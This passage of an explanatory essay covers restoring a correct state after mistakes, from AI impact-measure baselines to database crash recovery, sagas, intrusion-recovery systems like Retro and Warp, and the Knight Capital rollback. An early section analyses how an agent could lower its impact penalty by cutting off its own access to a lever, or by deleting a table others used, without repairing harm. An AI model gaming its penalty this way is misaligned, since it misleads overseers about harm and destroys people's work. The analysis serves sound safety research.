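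Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe course of action. Krakovna and her co-authors disagree, saying it represents what happens by default, good or bad, and is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause. A reader of Krakovna's post asked whether the measure should also reflect how acceptable the default is. Krakovna replied that this usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

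Part of the disagreement depends on which default people mean. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who introduced the comparison with inaction in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), used a world in which nobody ever turned the AI system on. Later researchers replaced this with an agent that is present but does nothing. These defaults give opposite results when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, because the driver would have kept steering if the agent had never been turned on, but nobody steers if the agent takes over and does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's version is safer in this case, though it doesn't help an agent decide what to do once the driver has let go.

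### When every action changes everything

The weather and many other real systems are chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement slightly alters the weather, which delays a child's conception by seconds, and a different person is born. Compared with a world where the agent did nothing, even its smallest action has enormous effects.

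Lindner and colleagues explain that chaotic changes make the penalty's weight hard to set. If the weight is high, the agent does nothing. If the designers lower it until the agent will act, the penalty may become too weak to prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish the damage from the chaotic changes. The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, since they can foresee more of the consequences of even small actions.

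Armstrong and Levinstein address this by comparing the two worlds on a long list of broad facts instead of every detail. Naiff and Goel mention the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as possible entries. The AI system estimates how likely each value is in the world with it and in the world without it. If it can't predict a chaotic quantity, its two estimates are close and the penalty stays small. This protection weakens as the system gets better at predicting, and Lindner and colleagues point out that a small disturbance can still change broad facts such as the weather.

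The list also has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if effects were measured by the amount of mass moved.

This is a reason to define the reference state for repair narrowly. The shop can work out what one stock count would have been without the false write-off, but nobody can work out how the whole world would have differed.

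### Lowering the penalty without repairing anything

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*. An agent is time-inconsistent if its preferences change over time in a way that gives it a reason to restrict its own later choices. The problem affects measures such as attainable utility, which depend on what the agent could do.

Suppose one of the extra goals is to pull a lever, and this goal has a value of 0.9ⁿ when the agent is n steps away. The agent's route to its real task starts ten steps from the lever, passes within two steps of it and ends ten steps away again. The value of the lever goal therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.81 and falls back to 0.35. A stepwise penalty that counts both increases and decreases adds 0.46 on the way in and 0.46 on the way out, for a total of 0.92. If the agent could first permanently block its own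 access to the lever, it would incur a single penalty of 0.35 and could then take the same route without further penalty. Its real task doesn't require the lever, so blocking access wouldn't interfere with that task.

Switching to the starting-state or inaction baseline doesn't remove the problem. Both baselines place the lever ten steps away, so the agent incurs a penalty for being closer. It could avoid the penalty by ensuring that it needs at least ten steps to reach the lever wherever it stands. A penalty that depends only on the condition of the world, such as whether a vase is whole, gives the agent much less room to do this, although a designer can also describe a lock on the agent as part of the world.

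An agent can lower its penalty by cutting off its own access to the lever, without repairing any harm. A falling penalty is therefore weak evidence that the world is closer to the state people wanted.

### From a penalty to a repair

Researchers designed these baselines to score an agent's next action, not to specify where a repair should end, so the calculations below are inferences from the baselines' definitions.

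After the customer's return, the stock record shows 77 units and the shelves hold 107. Distance here is the difference in units. Under the stepwise baseline, the false write-off is already part of the starting point, so doing nothing leaves the record at 77 and incurs no penalty. Booking the correction of +30 raises the record to 107, which is 30 away from what would happen by default, so the agent incurs a penalty of 30 for repairing its own mistake. A measure that ignored improvements would remove this penalty, but it still wouldn't give the agent a reason to book the correction.

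The inaction baseline is 85. The damaged record differs from it by 8 and the correct record differs by 22, so fully correcting the record raises the penalty. An agent that only minimized the penalty would add 8 to the record and stop.

In the open-door example, the inaction baseline gave the right answer partly because the penalty counted only the vase. If it also counted the groceries, the agent could lower its penalty by returning them to the store. The baseline is a good restoration target only when none of the agent's other effects should remain.

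This baseline can also require a harmful reversal. Naiff and Goel write that an agent using it should reverse its past actions as far as possible, "with no consideration for the possible harm that reversal may cause". Their claim is slightly too strong. Suppose closing the door locks out someone who has just stepped outside. In the world where the agent did nothing, that person would be back indoors, and a good distance measure would count the difference.

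Under this baseline, the agent isn't penalized for a reversal that takes away something people gained because of its action. In Waghmare and Sufi's database test, someone else added a row to the agent's table, and that row would not exist if the agent had done nothing. Deleting the table therefore brings the penalty to zero, even though it also deletes the other person's work.

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the result with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent would then close a door it had just opened, but would have no incentive to reverse changes that people have long relied on. However, the age of a mistake doesn't show whether anyone relies on it. If the shop found the false write-off a month later, it would still want the 30 units back in its record.

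A world without the agent can be useful as a minimum standard instead. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how good the outcome would be, by human preferences, if nobody deployed the agent, and they count anything worse as detrimental. An agent that does better has no reason to return to that level, so this standard doesn't push it to undo useful work. The standard can show that an agent has left people worse off, but many states would meet it, so it doesn't identify which one a repair should aim for.

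*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of state as part of the repair. In its example, an agent installs a malicious software update. The agent could cut the network connection, roll back the update, restore the latest trusted backup or wipe the disk, and each option leaves the computer in a different safe state. The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between written recovery plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough. They also rated whether a plan would cause new harm.

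Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery involves trade-offs without a single correct answer. That may be true of a compromised computer, where people weigh speed against thoroughness, but it is less true of the stock record, which anyone can check by counting what is on the shelves.

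## Database crash recovery: all finished work and no unfinished work

After a crash, a database should contain the effects of every committed transaction and of no other transaction. This leaves much less room for disagreement than recovery from a computer compromise, where the people who compared recovery plans often disagreed about which was better.

A *transaction* is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, such as taking money out of one account and adding it to another. When a program has made all the changes, it *commits* the transaction, which declares it final. The database must then keep the changes even if the power fails. If the power fails before the commit, the database must remove all of them.

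This reference state is exact, but it may never have existed on disk or in memory, so the database has to compute it.

### Why the disk is wrong after a crash

A database stores its data in blocks called pages. To save time, it changes pages in memory and copies them to disk later. A power cut wipes the memory and leaves some pages on disk without changes from committed transactions and others with changes from unfinished ones.

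Stricter rules could prevent this mixture, but they have drawbacks. The database could write every changed page to disk before each commit, which would slow down every transaction. It could also wait to write a page until the page contains no unfinished changes, but a busy page may always contain some and so might never reach the disk.

Most databases instead use *write-ahead logging*. They keep an ordered log of every change and follow two rules. The log on disk must contain what is needed to undo a change before the changed page replaces the old version on disk, so that the database can remove unfinished work after a crash. The log on disk must also contain all of a transaction's entries, including the commit, before the transaction counts as committed, so that the database can restore finished work.

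*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method built on such a log. IBM's Db2, Microsoft's SQL Server and many other databases use it.

### A power cut during two transactions

Suppose a shop's database stores its mug count, 60, on one page and its plate count, 50, on another. Transaction T1 records a delivery of 24 mugs and then subtracts 4 that arrived broken. Transaction T2 records an order for 15 mugs and 5 plates. They run at the same time, and the power fails after T1 commits but before T2 does.

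| Log entry | Transaction | Change | New count in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | mugs +24 | 84 mugs |
| 2 | T2 | mugs −15 | 69 mugs |
| 3 | T2 | plates −5 | 45 plates |
| 4 | T1 | mugs −4 | 65 mugs |
| 5 | T1 | commit | – |

The database wrote the mug page to disk just after entry 2 and never wrote the plate page, so after the power cut the disk shows 69 mugs and 50 plates. The 69 leaves out 15 mugs that the unfinished order subtracted and still includes the 4 broken mugs. The correct state is 60 + 24 − 4 = 80 mugs and 50 plates. The mug count was never 80 before the crash.

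Each page also stores the number of the last log entry applied to it. On disk, the mug page stores 2 and the plate page stores 0. ARIES uses these numbers during its three passes through the log.

The *analysis pass* reads the log forward from the last checkpoint. In ARIES, a checkpoint is a log entry, not a copy of the data, and it lists the transactions in progress and the changed pages that may not have reached the disk. The analysis pass finds that T1 committed and T2 did not, and determines where the next pass must start.

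The *redo pass* reads forward and repeats every change that is missing from the disk, including those of T2. The mug page carries the number 2, so the database skips entries 1 and 2 and applies entry 4, which lowers the count from 69 to 65. The plate page carries the number 0, so the database applies entry 3, which lowers the count from 50 to 45. Both pages now match what was in memory when the power failed.

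The *undo pass* reads backward and reverses T2's changes, latest first. It adds 5 plates and then 15 mugs, logs these actions as entries 6 and 7, and marks the end of T2 with entry 8.

| Moment | Mugs | Last entry on mug page | Plates | Last entry on plate page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both transactions | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| In memory, just before the power cut | 65 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| On disk, after the power cut | 69 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
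| After analysis | 69 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| After redo | 65 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| After undo | 80 | 7 | 50 | 6 |

### Why ARIES repeats work it is about to remove

Some earlier systems repeated only the committed changes, which avoided subtracting 5 plates in one pass and adding them back in the next. Mohan and colleagues show that this shortcut can corrupt data when two transactions change different records on the same page or change the same count.

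For example, suppose the database last wrote the mug page to disk after entry 1, with a count of 84. The shortcut skips entry 2, because T2 never committed, and applies entry 4. The count is now 80, which is correct, and the page carries the number 4. The undo pass then compares entry 2 with the page. Since 4 is higher than 2, the page appears to include entry 2's subtraction of 15 mugs, so the database adds 15 back and ends with 95 instead of 80.

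ARIES avoids this by repeating every change. It subtracts 15 and then 4 to reach 65, then adds 15 back to reach 80. After the redo pass, the number on a page always correctly indicates which changes the page contains.

### Undoing a change when others have changed the same page

The undo pass reverses T2's subtraction of 15 mugs by adding 15 to the current count. Restoring 84, the count before T2's subtraction, would erase T1's later subtraction of the broken mugs, which is committed work. The log entry therefore records the operation, "subtract 15".

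Copying back the old value would be safe if T2 had held an exclusive lock on the mug count. An *exclusive lock* makes other transactions wait before they use the same data, so T1 could not have subtracted anything until T2 finished. ARIES also supports looser locks that let several transactions add to and subtract from the same count at once. This is useful in a bank, where many transfers change the same branch total.

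Sometimes the data has also moved. Mohan and colleagues give the example of an index, which a database uses to find records quickly. One transaction inserts an entry on page 10, and another moves it to page 20 while reorganizing the index. If the first transaction then fails, restoring the old page 10 would leave the unwanted entry on page 20. ARIES instead searches the index again and deletes the entry from page 20. This is called *logical undo* because it reverses the effect of a change, even if that requires changing different bytes on a different page.

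Some effects of an unfinished transaction have to stay. When a transaction enlarges a file to make room for its data, other transactions may store records in the new space and commit. Shrinking the file again would destroy their records, so ARIES marks the enlargement in the log so that the undo pass skips it. "No unfinished work" therefore covers the data people entered but not every change to how the disk stores it.

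A crash can also interrupt a transaction that spans several databases after one database has promised to commit but before it has received the final decision. In that database, the transaction is neither finished nor unfinished. ARIES restores its changes and locks them until the decision arrives.

### When the power fails again during recovery

Entries 6 and 7 in the example are *compensation log records*. Each one describes an undo action and points to the next change that still needs undoing. Entry 6 describes adding back the 5 plates and points to entry 2, the order for mugs.

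Suppose the power fails again just after entry 6 reaches the disk. The new recovery repeats the whole history, including the part of the undo that the first recovery logged. It subtracts 5 plates for entry 3 and adds them back for entry 6, which gives 50. The undo pass then starts at entry 6. This entry is a compensation log record, which ARIES never undoes, so ARIES follows the entry's pointer to entry 2 and adds back the mugs. Without the pointer, it could add the plates a second time and end with 55.

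According to Mohan and colleagues, several products from IBM and Tandem could undo a change more than once, and some could also undo their own undo actions. They write that this caused "severe problems in real-life customer situations". ARIES writes at most one compensation log record for each change, however many times recovery restarts.

The same records let a program undo part of a transaction and continue. In one of the paper's examples, a transaction makes four changes, undoes the last two, and makes two more before the system crashes. The redo pass repeats every step that had not reached the disk, including the two undo actions. The undo pass reverses changes 6, 5, 2 and 1, and skips 3 and 4 because the program had already undone them.

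### Stopping the replay at a chosen moment

A log can also rebuild a database after the disk itself fails. The operator loads an older copy of the data and replays the log from there. The operator can also stop the replay early to restore the database to an earlier moment, which is called *point-in-time recovery*. Its reference state differs from that of crash recovery because it includes only the work committed by the moment the operator chooses.

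*Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, explains the procedure. The operator makes a *base backup*, which is a copy of all the database's files, and PostgreSQL keeps archiving its log. People can use the database while the backup runs, so the copied files may not match each other, but replaying the log corrects them.

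PostgreSQL normally replays the log to the end. An operator who wants to stop earlier can name a date and time, a label that someone placed in the log beforehand, or a transaction number. *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* (Fercot, 2023) also lists a position in the log and the earliest moment at which the restored files are consistent. According to the manual, transaction numbers are hard to use because operators have no accurate way of finding the right one. Fercot, who designs database backups, recommends looking for the target with `pg_waldump`, a program that prints the contents of the log.

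The target moment must be later than the end of the base backup. If the replay ends before reaching the target, PostgreSQL reports an error. Before version 13, as Fercot points out, it opened the database anyway, so an operator could have mistaken the result for the state they had asked for.

In crash recovery, the commit entry in the log determines whether a change belongs in the database, but the log can't show whether an operator has picked the right moment to restore to. The manual therefore advises operators to keep users out, inspect the restored data, and start again if it isn't what they wanted. It also tells them to copy the damaged database before restoring, if they have the space.

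In the manual's example, someone drops an important table at 5:15 pm on Tuesday and notices at noon on Wednesday. The operator restores the database to 5:14 pm, which brings back the table but loses nearly 19 hours of other work. This happens because PostgreSQL can restore only the whole group of databases on a server, not a single table. Choosing a transaction number doesn't help, since it only sets where the restore stops. Restoring the snapshot in the stock example lost later work in the same way.

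PostgreSQL keeps the missing work in a separate history. After each such recovery, it starts a new *timeline*, a numbered sequence of log files. The timeline number is part of each file's name, so the new log can't overwrite the old one. If the operator later decides that 5:14 pm was a bad choice, they can still restore the database to a moment on Wednesday morning in the original history, or try several moments in turn. A file records where each timeline branched off, and operators can add a note to it explaining why.

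This makes it possible to choose a different moment later, but it doesn't combine the two histories. The restored table is in one timeline and Wednesday morning's orders are in the other, so someone still has to copy the orders across.

### When other people have already seen the change

Crash recovery can remove an unfinished transaction cleanly because locks normally stop other transactions from reading its changes, so nobody has acted on them. But when a transaction takes hours or days, its locks make everyone else who needs the same data wait.

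Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) describe this problem in *SAGAS* and propose a way around it. Long transactions are also more likely to cause *deadlocks*, in which transactions wait for each other's locks and none can continue. In an analysis they cite, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a transaction that uses twice as much data causes 16 times as many deadlocks.

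They suggest splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and call the series a *saga*. Each short transaction commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step that may need undoing, so C₁ counteracts T₁, C₂ counteracts T₂, and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

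Either the whole saga finishes, or the system compensates for every completed step in reverse order.

Their example is a customer who books seats on several flights. Suppose the first flight has 80 reservations, the customer's booking makes 81, and three other people then bring the total to 84. If the customer's later flights are full and the saga has to stop, C₁ must subtract one reservation and leave 83. Writing back the old value of 80 would also cancel the other three people's reservations.

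The arithmetic is the same as for the mugs, but the reference state is weaker. Garcia-Molina and Salem require a compensating transaction to undo its step only "from a semantic point of view", and don't require undoing other transactions that have read the temporary booking. If the airline turned somebody away while the booking existed, cancelling it doesn't bring that person back, just as correcting the stock count didn't bring back the shop's lost customer.

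The database also has to be consistent between steps, because other people can see it then. Suppose T₁ takes money out of one account and T₃ pays it into another. If the program holds the amount only in its own memory between the two steps, an audit run at that point will find money missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest recording the amount in the database as money in transit, so that the total is right at every step.

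Recovery from a crash is harder too. ARIES needs only the data and the log, but a saga system also needs the code of the compensating transactions, which must survive the crash. If a bug in that code makes a compensating transaction fail every time it runs, the saga can neither finish nor go back. Programmers can supply a second version of the code or correct the first by hand. Garcia-Molina and Salem admit that relying on manual repair isn't elegant, but other users can keep working in the meantime because the saga holds no locks.

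Some steps can be only roughly undone, or not at all. The system can send a second letter explaining a mistake in the first, or ask the bank to stop a cheque, but it may have no way to call back a missile. For some jobs, finishing the remaining steps is better than undoing the completed ones. If a crash interrupts a bank's monthly interest payments, the system can keep the payments it has already made and continue with the remaining accounts. It then needs no compensating transactions, as long as each remaining step eventually succeeds.

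### A committed mistake counts as good

If the power failed at the end of the stock example, after each entry had committed as its own transaction, ARIES would restore the false count of 77. This is the correct result by the database's definition.

The log records that the agent subtracted 30 and when, but not whether the goods were damaged. A commit means only that a program marked its work as final, so the database preserves the false write-off through a power cut just as it preserves the sales. To remove the write-off and keep the later entries, someone has to identify it as wrong and then find out which later work depended on it.

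## Removing one bad action from a computer's history

*Selective undo* removes one past action and its consequences while keeping the legitimate work done since. Its goal is the harm-removed state. A single correction was enough for the stock count, but on a whole computer, software usually has to restore the state from before the harmful act and rerun the later work without that act.

### Rewind, repair and replay

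Brown and Patterson applied this idea to an e-mail server in *Undo for Operators* (2003). Suppose the operator, the person who runs the server, sets up a spam filter incorrectly and takes days to find out why mail is disappearing. Restoring a backup would remove the faulty filter, but also every message that had arrived since the backup.

Their system works in three steps. *Rewind* restores a snapshot of everything on the server's disks, from the operating system to the mailboxes. During *repair*, the operator corrects the filter or makes any other change, including installing different mail software. *Replay* then repeats what users and outside senders asked the server to do after the snapshot.

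Rewind copies back raw data because the operator may not know what the fault damaged. Replay can't copy the later data forward, because that would overwrite the repair. A program between the users and the server therefore logs each request before the server handles it, so the log includes messages that the faulty filter threw away. During replay, the repaired server handles these requests again and may produce different results, whereas a database using a write-ahead log repeats the changes it made the first time.

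A request also has to mean the same thing when the server runs it again. Mail programs often refer to a message by its position in a folder. If the corrected filter lets in an extra message, "delete message 12" may delete the wrong one. The system therefore gives every message a permanent identifier and uses it in the log.

### When users remember a different past

After the replay, a user may look for a message they read yesterday and find that the corrected filter has removed it. Most differences like this are improvements the repair was meant to bring, so Brown and Patterson deal only with changes to things people have already seen. Their system stores a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the replayed version. It treats a missing or altered message as a conflict, but not a new message or a different order.

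In most conflicts, the system puts an apology in the user's mailbox explaining what changed and why. If the user had saved a message in a folder that no longer exists, the system recreates the folder inside another called Lost&Found.

Users may also have acted on what they saw. Suppose someone read a message, decided it was worthless and deleted it. If the repair changes the message's text, they might have wanted to keep it. The system can't determine this, so it cancels the deletion and informs the user, because losing a message would be worse for them than getting an unnecessary notice.

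The system doesn't replay requests that the user saw fail. If the server rejects a folder name, the user will probably choose another, so it would make no sense to create the first folder later, even though the repaired server might accept its name. The system also doesn't deliver a message if the sender has already received a final rejection, because the sender may have responded in some other way. To give the operator time for a repair, the system typically delays the final rejection by four hours and immediately tells the sender that it will keep trying. Brown and Patterson don't try to recall mail that users have already sent to other servers.

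They measured time and storage use with a simulated internet provider that had 10,000 users at its busiest time of day. Logging added 484 milliseconds to a typical mail-reading session. The log grew by 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, not counting junk data written by a bug, so a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of logs. Rewinding took 9 minutes and 50 seconds. A built-in method took 8 seconds, but the operator couldn't reverse it.

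Replay was the slowest part. The system replayed 8.8 requests per second, while up to 6.7 per second had arrived in the original run. At these rates, replaying a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours. During that time, new mail waits and users can read their mailboxes but not change them. The tests show that the method is feasible, but not how well people would use it, because they did not include human operators.

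### Tracing damage through a database

Replaying everything is wasteful if the mistake affected only a small part of the later work. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) describes how to find that part in a database. A later transaction is affected if it read data written by the harmful transaction or by another affected transaction.

Suppose an agent wrongly changes a shop's price for a mug from $10 to $4, and three legitimate transactions follow.

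| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Recorded result | Result without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: agent changes the price | – | mug price | $4 | $10 |
| T2: customer orders 5 mugs | mug price | order total | $20 | $50 |
| T3: 12 plates arrive | plate count | plate count | 62 plates | 62 plates |
| T4: shop awards a point per $10 spent | order total | points | 2 points | 5 points |

The trace starts with the mug price, the only item that T1 wrote. T2 read the price, so the order total it wrote is damaged too. T3 read only the plate count and is unaffected. T4 never used the mug price, but it read the damaged order total, so its points are also wrong.

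Restoring the price to $10 and leaving the rest alone would keep an order total and points calculated from a false price. The database therefore has to undo T4, T2 and T1, but not T3. The customer's order was legitimate, so the database should then run T2 and T4 again, which gives $50 and 5 points. This requires the original request for five mugs as well as the old values. It also requires a record of what each transaction read, which an ordinary write-ahead log doesn't provide.

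A later change can stop the damage from spreading. If the manager had set the price to $11 without looking at the old price, T1 would not have affected later orders, and the repair should leave the price at $11.

This test can also mark too much work as affected. In the stock example, each sale or return reads the current count before writing a new one, so the test marks everything after the false write-off as affected, although the agent could correct the count without re-running any of it. If a program read the whole price list to find the price of a plate, the test would also mark it as affected by the mug price, which it never uses.

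On a whole computer, such false connections spread quickly. An earlier recovery system, Taser, traced damage in a similar way and rolled back the affected files. On the six attacks its designers had used to test it, its most thorough setting undid legitimate work every time, and its least thorough setting missed part of the damage in four.

### Re-running only what changed

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that repairs Linux computers after a break-in, and compares it with Taser. Retro is designed to produce the harm-removed state, "as if the offending actions never took place, but all legitimate actions remained". It regularly takes snapshots of the files and records which programs read or changed them. These records form a graph whose links show how one action could have influenced another.

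In their main example, an attacker named Eve adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. The administrator then adds an account for Alice, who logs in. Once the administrator identifies Eve's action, Retro repairs the computer as follows:

1. It restores the password file to a version from before the attack and replaces Eve's change with one that writes nothing.
2. It repeats the addition of Alice's account, because that command read a file that is now different.
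3. It checks Alice's login, which also read the file. It runs only the small function that looks up Alice's entry. The answer is the same as before, so Retro leaves the rest of the login alone.

The third step is the main difference between Retro and simple tracing. When one of an action's inputs came from a damaged file, Retro checks whether the part the action used is different, rather than assuming that the action changed. Some software that runs AI agents now makes similar dependency checks.

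Skipping the login also avoids a practical problem, because Retro can't repeat a network login alone. Each login negotiates new encryption keys, and Alice's computer is no longer there to take part.

The table shows how many programs and files Retro had to repair with and without this check.

| Attack | Programs and files, with check | Programs and files, without check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed administrator password | 1 and 4 | 430 and 274 |
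| Deleted traces from system logs | 59 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Eve's attack | 58 and 75 | 513 and 300 |
| Replaced login program | 530 and 303 | 530 and 303 |

The check didn't help with the replaced login program because every later login had run the attacker's version. Retro prompted the administrator to redo each session by hand. Kim and colleagues admit that this would be impractical on a real system, where the administrator might instead inspect the files those sessions had touched.

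The first two attacks in the table came from a *honeypot*, a computer that the researchers left open to real attackers for three weeks. They designed the other two to be difficult, and added the six attacks from the Taser study. Retro repaired the damage in all ten tests and kept the legitimate work. According to the paper's summary, six repairs needed no user input, two needed the user to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed the user to redo some work. However, the individual results show only five repairs without input, because the changed password also required an answer from the user.

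Retro added 35% to the running time of a website for submitting conference papers and 89–127% to that of heavier workloads. A spare processor core removed nearly all the slowdown on the website and reduced it to 18–33% for the heavier workloads. Retro produced 4 GB of logs a day on the website and 100–150 GB a day on the heavier workloads, so a 2 TB disk could hold more than a year of the website's logs but only about two weeks of the heaviest workload's. Once Retro deletes the logs of an attack, it can no longer work out the harm-removed state.

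### Finding the harmful act

With Retro, the administrator has to identify the action that let the attacker in. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, removed this requirement for attacks that exploit a software fault. Their system, Warp, starts from a correction to the faulty software, so the administrator doesn't need to know whether an attack happened. Warp applies the correction retroactively and repeats the page requests that had used the faulty code. If a request gives the same result as before, it didn't exploit the fault. If the result differs, Warp keeps the new result and repeats any later work that depended on the old one.

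Warp can't find every harmful act this way. When an attacker uses a stolen password, the corrected software accepts their requests just as it accepts the real user's. Corrected software would also accept the agent's false write-off, because the stock program was working correctly when it recorded the write-off.

Chandra and colleagues tested Warp with 100 simulated users on a wiki, a website whose users edit shared pages. Warp repaired all six attack scenarios. Five repairs started from a software fix, and the sixth started when the administrator cancelled a mistaken grant of permissions. Four repairs required no decisions from users. The other two left conflicts for four users in total, all of whom had either been tricked into acting or used permissions they shouldn't have had.

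Some of the attacks ran malicious code in users' browsers, so the server couldn't tell whether a user or the code had made an edit. Warp therefore records each user's typing and clicks and repeats them on the repaired page in a copy of the browser. It uses a three-way merge, like the one in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, to fit the user's typing to the changed text. In a test with eight victims, this preserved everyone's edits when the attacker had only added text to their pages, but all eight had a conflict when the attacker had overwritten the pages.

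Warp reduced the number of pages the wiki could serve by 24–27%. Repairing an attack that affected few users took 18 seconds, compared with 180 seconds of server time for the original activity. But two attacks forced Warp to repeat nearly all of that activity, and those repairs took more than 27 minutes, over nine times as long as the original.

### When the same work gives a different result

These methods also need programs to behave as they did before. When Retro removed Eve's account and added Alice's again, the computer would have given Alice a different user number, forcing Retro to repeat her whole session. Kim and colleagues changed the command that adds accounts so that it first tried Alice's original number. Her number would have been different if Eve had never broken in, but keeping the original hurts nobody and avoids a lot of unnecessary repair.

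Random numbers and the current time can also change the result. Warp reuses the recorded values when it can. Otherwise, more than one repaired state may be possible, and Chandra and colleagues guarantee only that Warp will produce one of them. That state may not be the closest to the one before the repair, so some of the repair's changes may have nothing to do with the attack.

Recording the connections between actions is difficult too, especially on a website that handles many requests at once. *Ancora* (2025) describes how hard it is to match a changed file or database row to the request that caused it. It tries to solve this by first isolating all the operating-system calls that a single malicious request set off.

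### Decisions that software can't repeat

In the mug example, running the order again at $10 gives a total of $50. But the customer chose five mugs when the price was $4. At the correct price, they might have bought one or none, and there is no way to tell from the log.

Brown and Patterson's system cancels a deletion if the deletion may have depended on text that has since changed. Warp keeps a user's action if the action can still be repeated on the repaired page. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a bank website that showed a balance of $1,000 when the correct balance was $2,000. If the user's clicks still work on the corrected page, Warp reports no conflict, even though the user may have held back a payment because of the false balance. The bank's programmers can add a rule to flag such changes, but they have to decide in advance which information matters.

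The shop should ask the customer before rerunning the mug order. Charging $50 for an order the customer placed at $20 would be a new harm, even though $50 is the correct result of the calculation.

### Effects outside the system

Repair is harder when the harmful action has affected other computers. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) extends the approach to websites that exchange data. Its system, Aire, passes repairs from one service to another and can work even when some are temporarily offline. Aire recovered from four realistic attacks and increased processor use by 19–30% on a question-and-answer site.

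No such system can take back information that someone has already seen. In one of the Retro tests, a student gained access to a professor's grade file and changed it, and an accomplice copied it. Retro restored the grades and repeated the copy command, which now failed, and it prepared a notice to inform the attackers of the failure. But if the accomplice had already read the grades, removing the copy would not make them secret again.

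## Software rollback: Knight Capital in 2012 and Azure Front Door in 2025

Retro and Warp can remove one bad action from a system's history because they record what each later action read. Companies that run large online services rarely keep such detailed records. When a new release causes problems, their engineers usually reinstall the previous version, which becomes the reference state.

Rolling back has two advantages over *fixing forward*, which means keeping the new version and releasing a correction to it. The previous version has recently served real customers, while a correction written during an outage has never run in production. Engineers can also roll back before they understand the fault, but they can't start writing a correction until they know what to correct.

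Rolling back software works if the old version was sound and can still handle everything around it, including stored data, incoming requests and other servers. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after old code received orders meant for new code. In Microsoft's Azure Front Door outage in October 2025, the stored version labelled as good already contained the fault.

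### Seven servers out of eight

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had to change its software to take part. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The change affected SMARS, a router that received a customer's order, known as a *parent order*, and sent one or more *child orders* to exchanges to carry it out. A flag, or yes-or-no marker, determined how the router handled certain orders. Years earlier, it had switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag to switch on the new code.

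| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete, and doesn't retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" |
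| 9:30 am | The market opens, and orders with the flag start Power Peg on the eighth server |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse |
| About 10:15 am | Knight stops sending the orders |

The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system registered that they were complete, but this information never reached the router.

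In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 of those stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The early e-mails gave Knight a chance to find the missed server before trading began. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, which no automatic control enforced. Because the account held positions from several sources, the staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

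### Why removing the new code made the losses worse

Both the code on the servers and the orders arriving at them had changed in the previous few days. Going back to the old code must have looked safe because it had worked for years, but it would reverse only the change to the code.

| | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Router works normally | Power Peg sends child orders without stopping |
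| New code | Router works normally | Router handles the new program correctly |

Until the installation began on 27 July, all eight servers ran the old code and no orders carried the flag. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers had the new code and received flagged orders, which was the combination Knight had planned. The eighth server also received flagged orders but still ran the old code.

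Staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which put them in the same condition as the eighth. This restored the earlier software but not the earlier orders, so the system entered a state it had never been in. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the removal raised the proportion of new flagged orders that started Power Peg from one in eight to all. The SEC doesn't give the actual distribution or the time of the removal.

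Knight had other ways to stop the damage. It could have installed the new code on the eighth server, once staff discovered that this server was different. It could have stopped accepting flagged orders, which would have made the old code safe again. It could also have disconnected the router from the market, which would have required no diagnosis. The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

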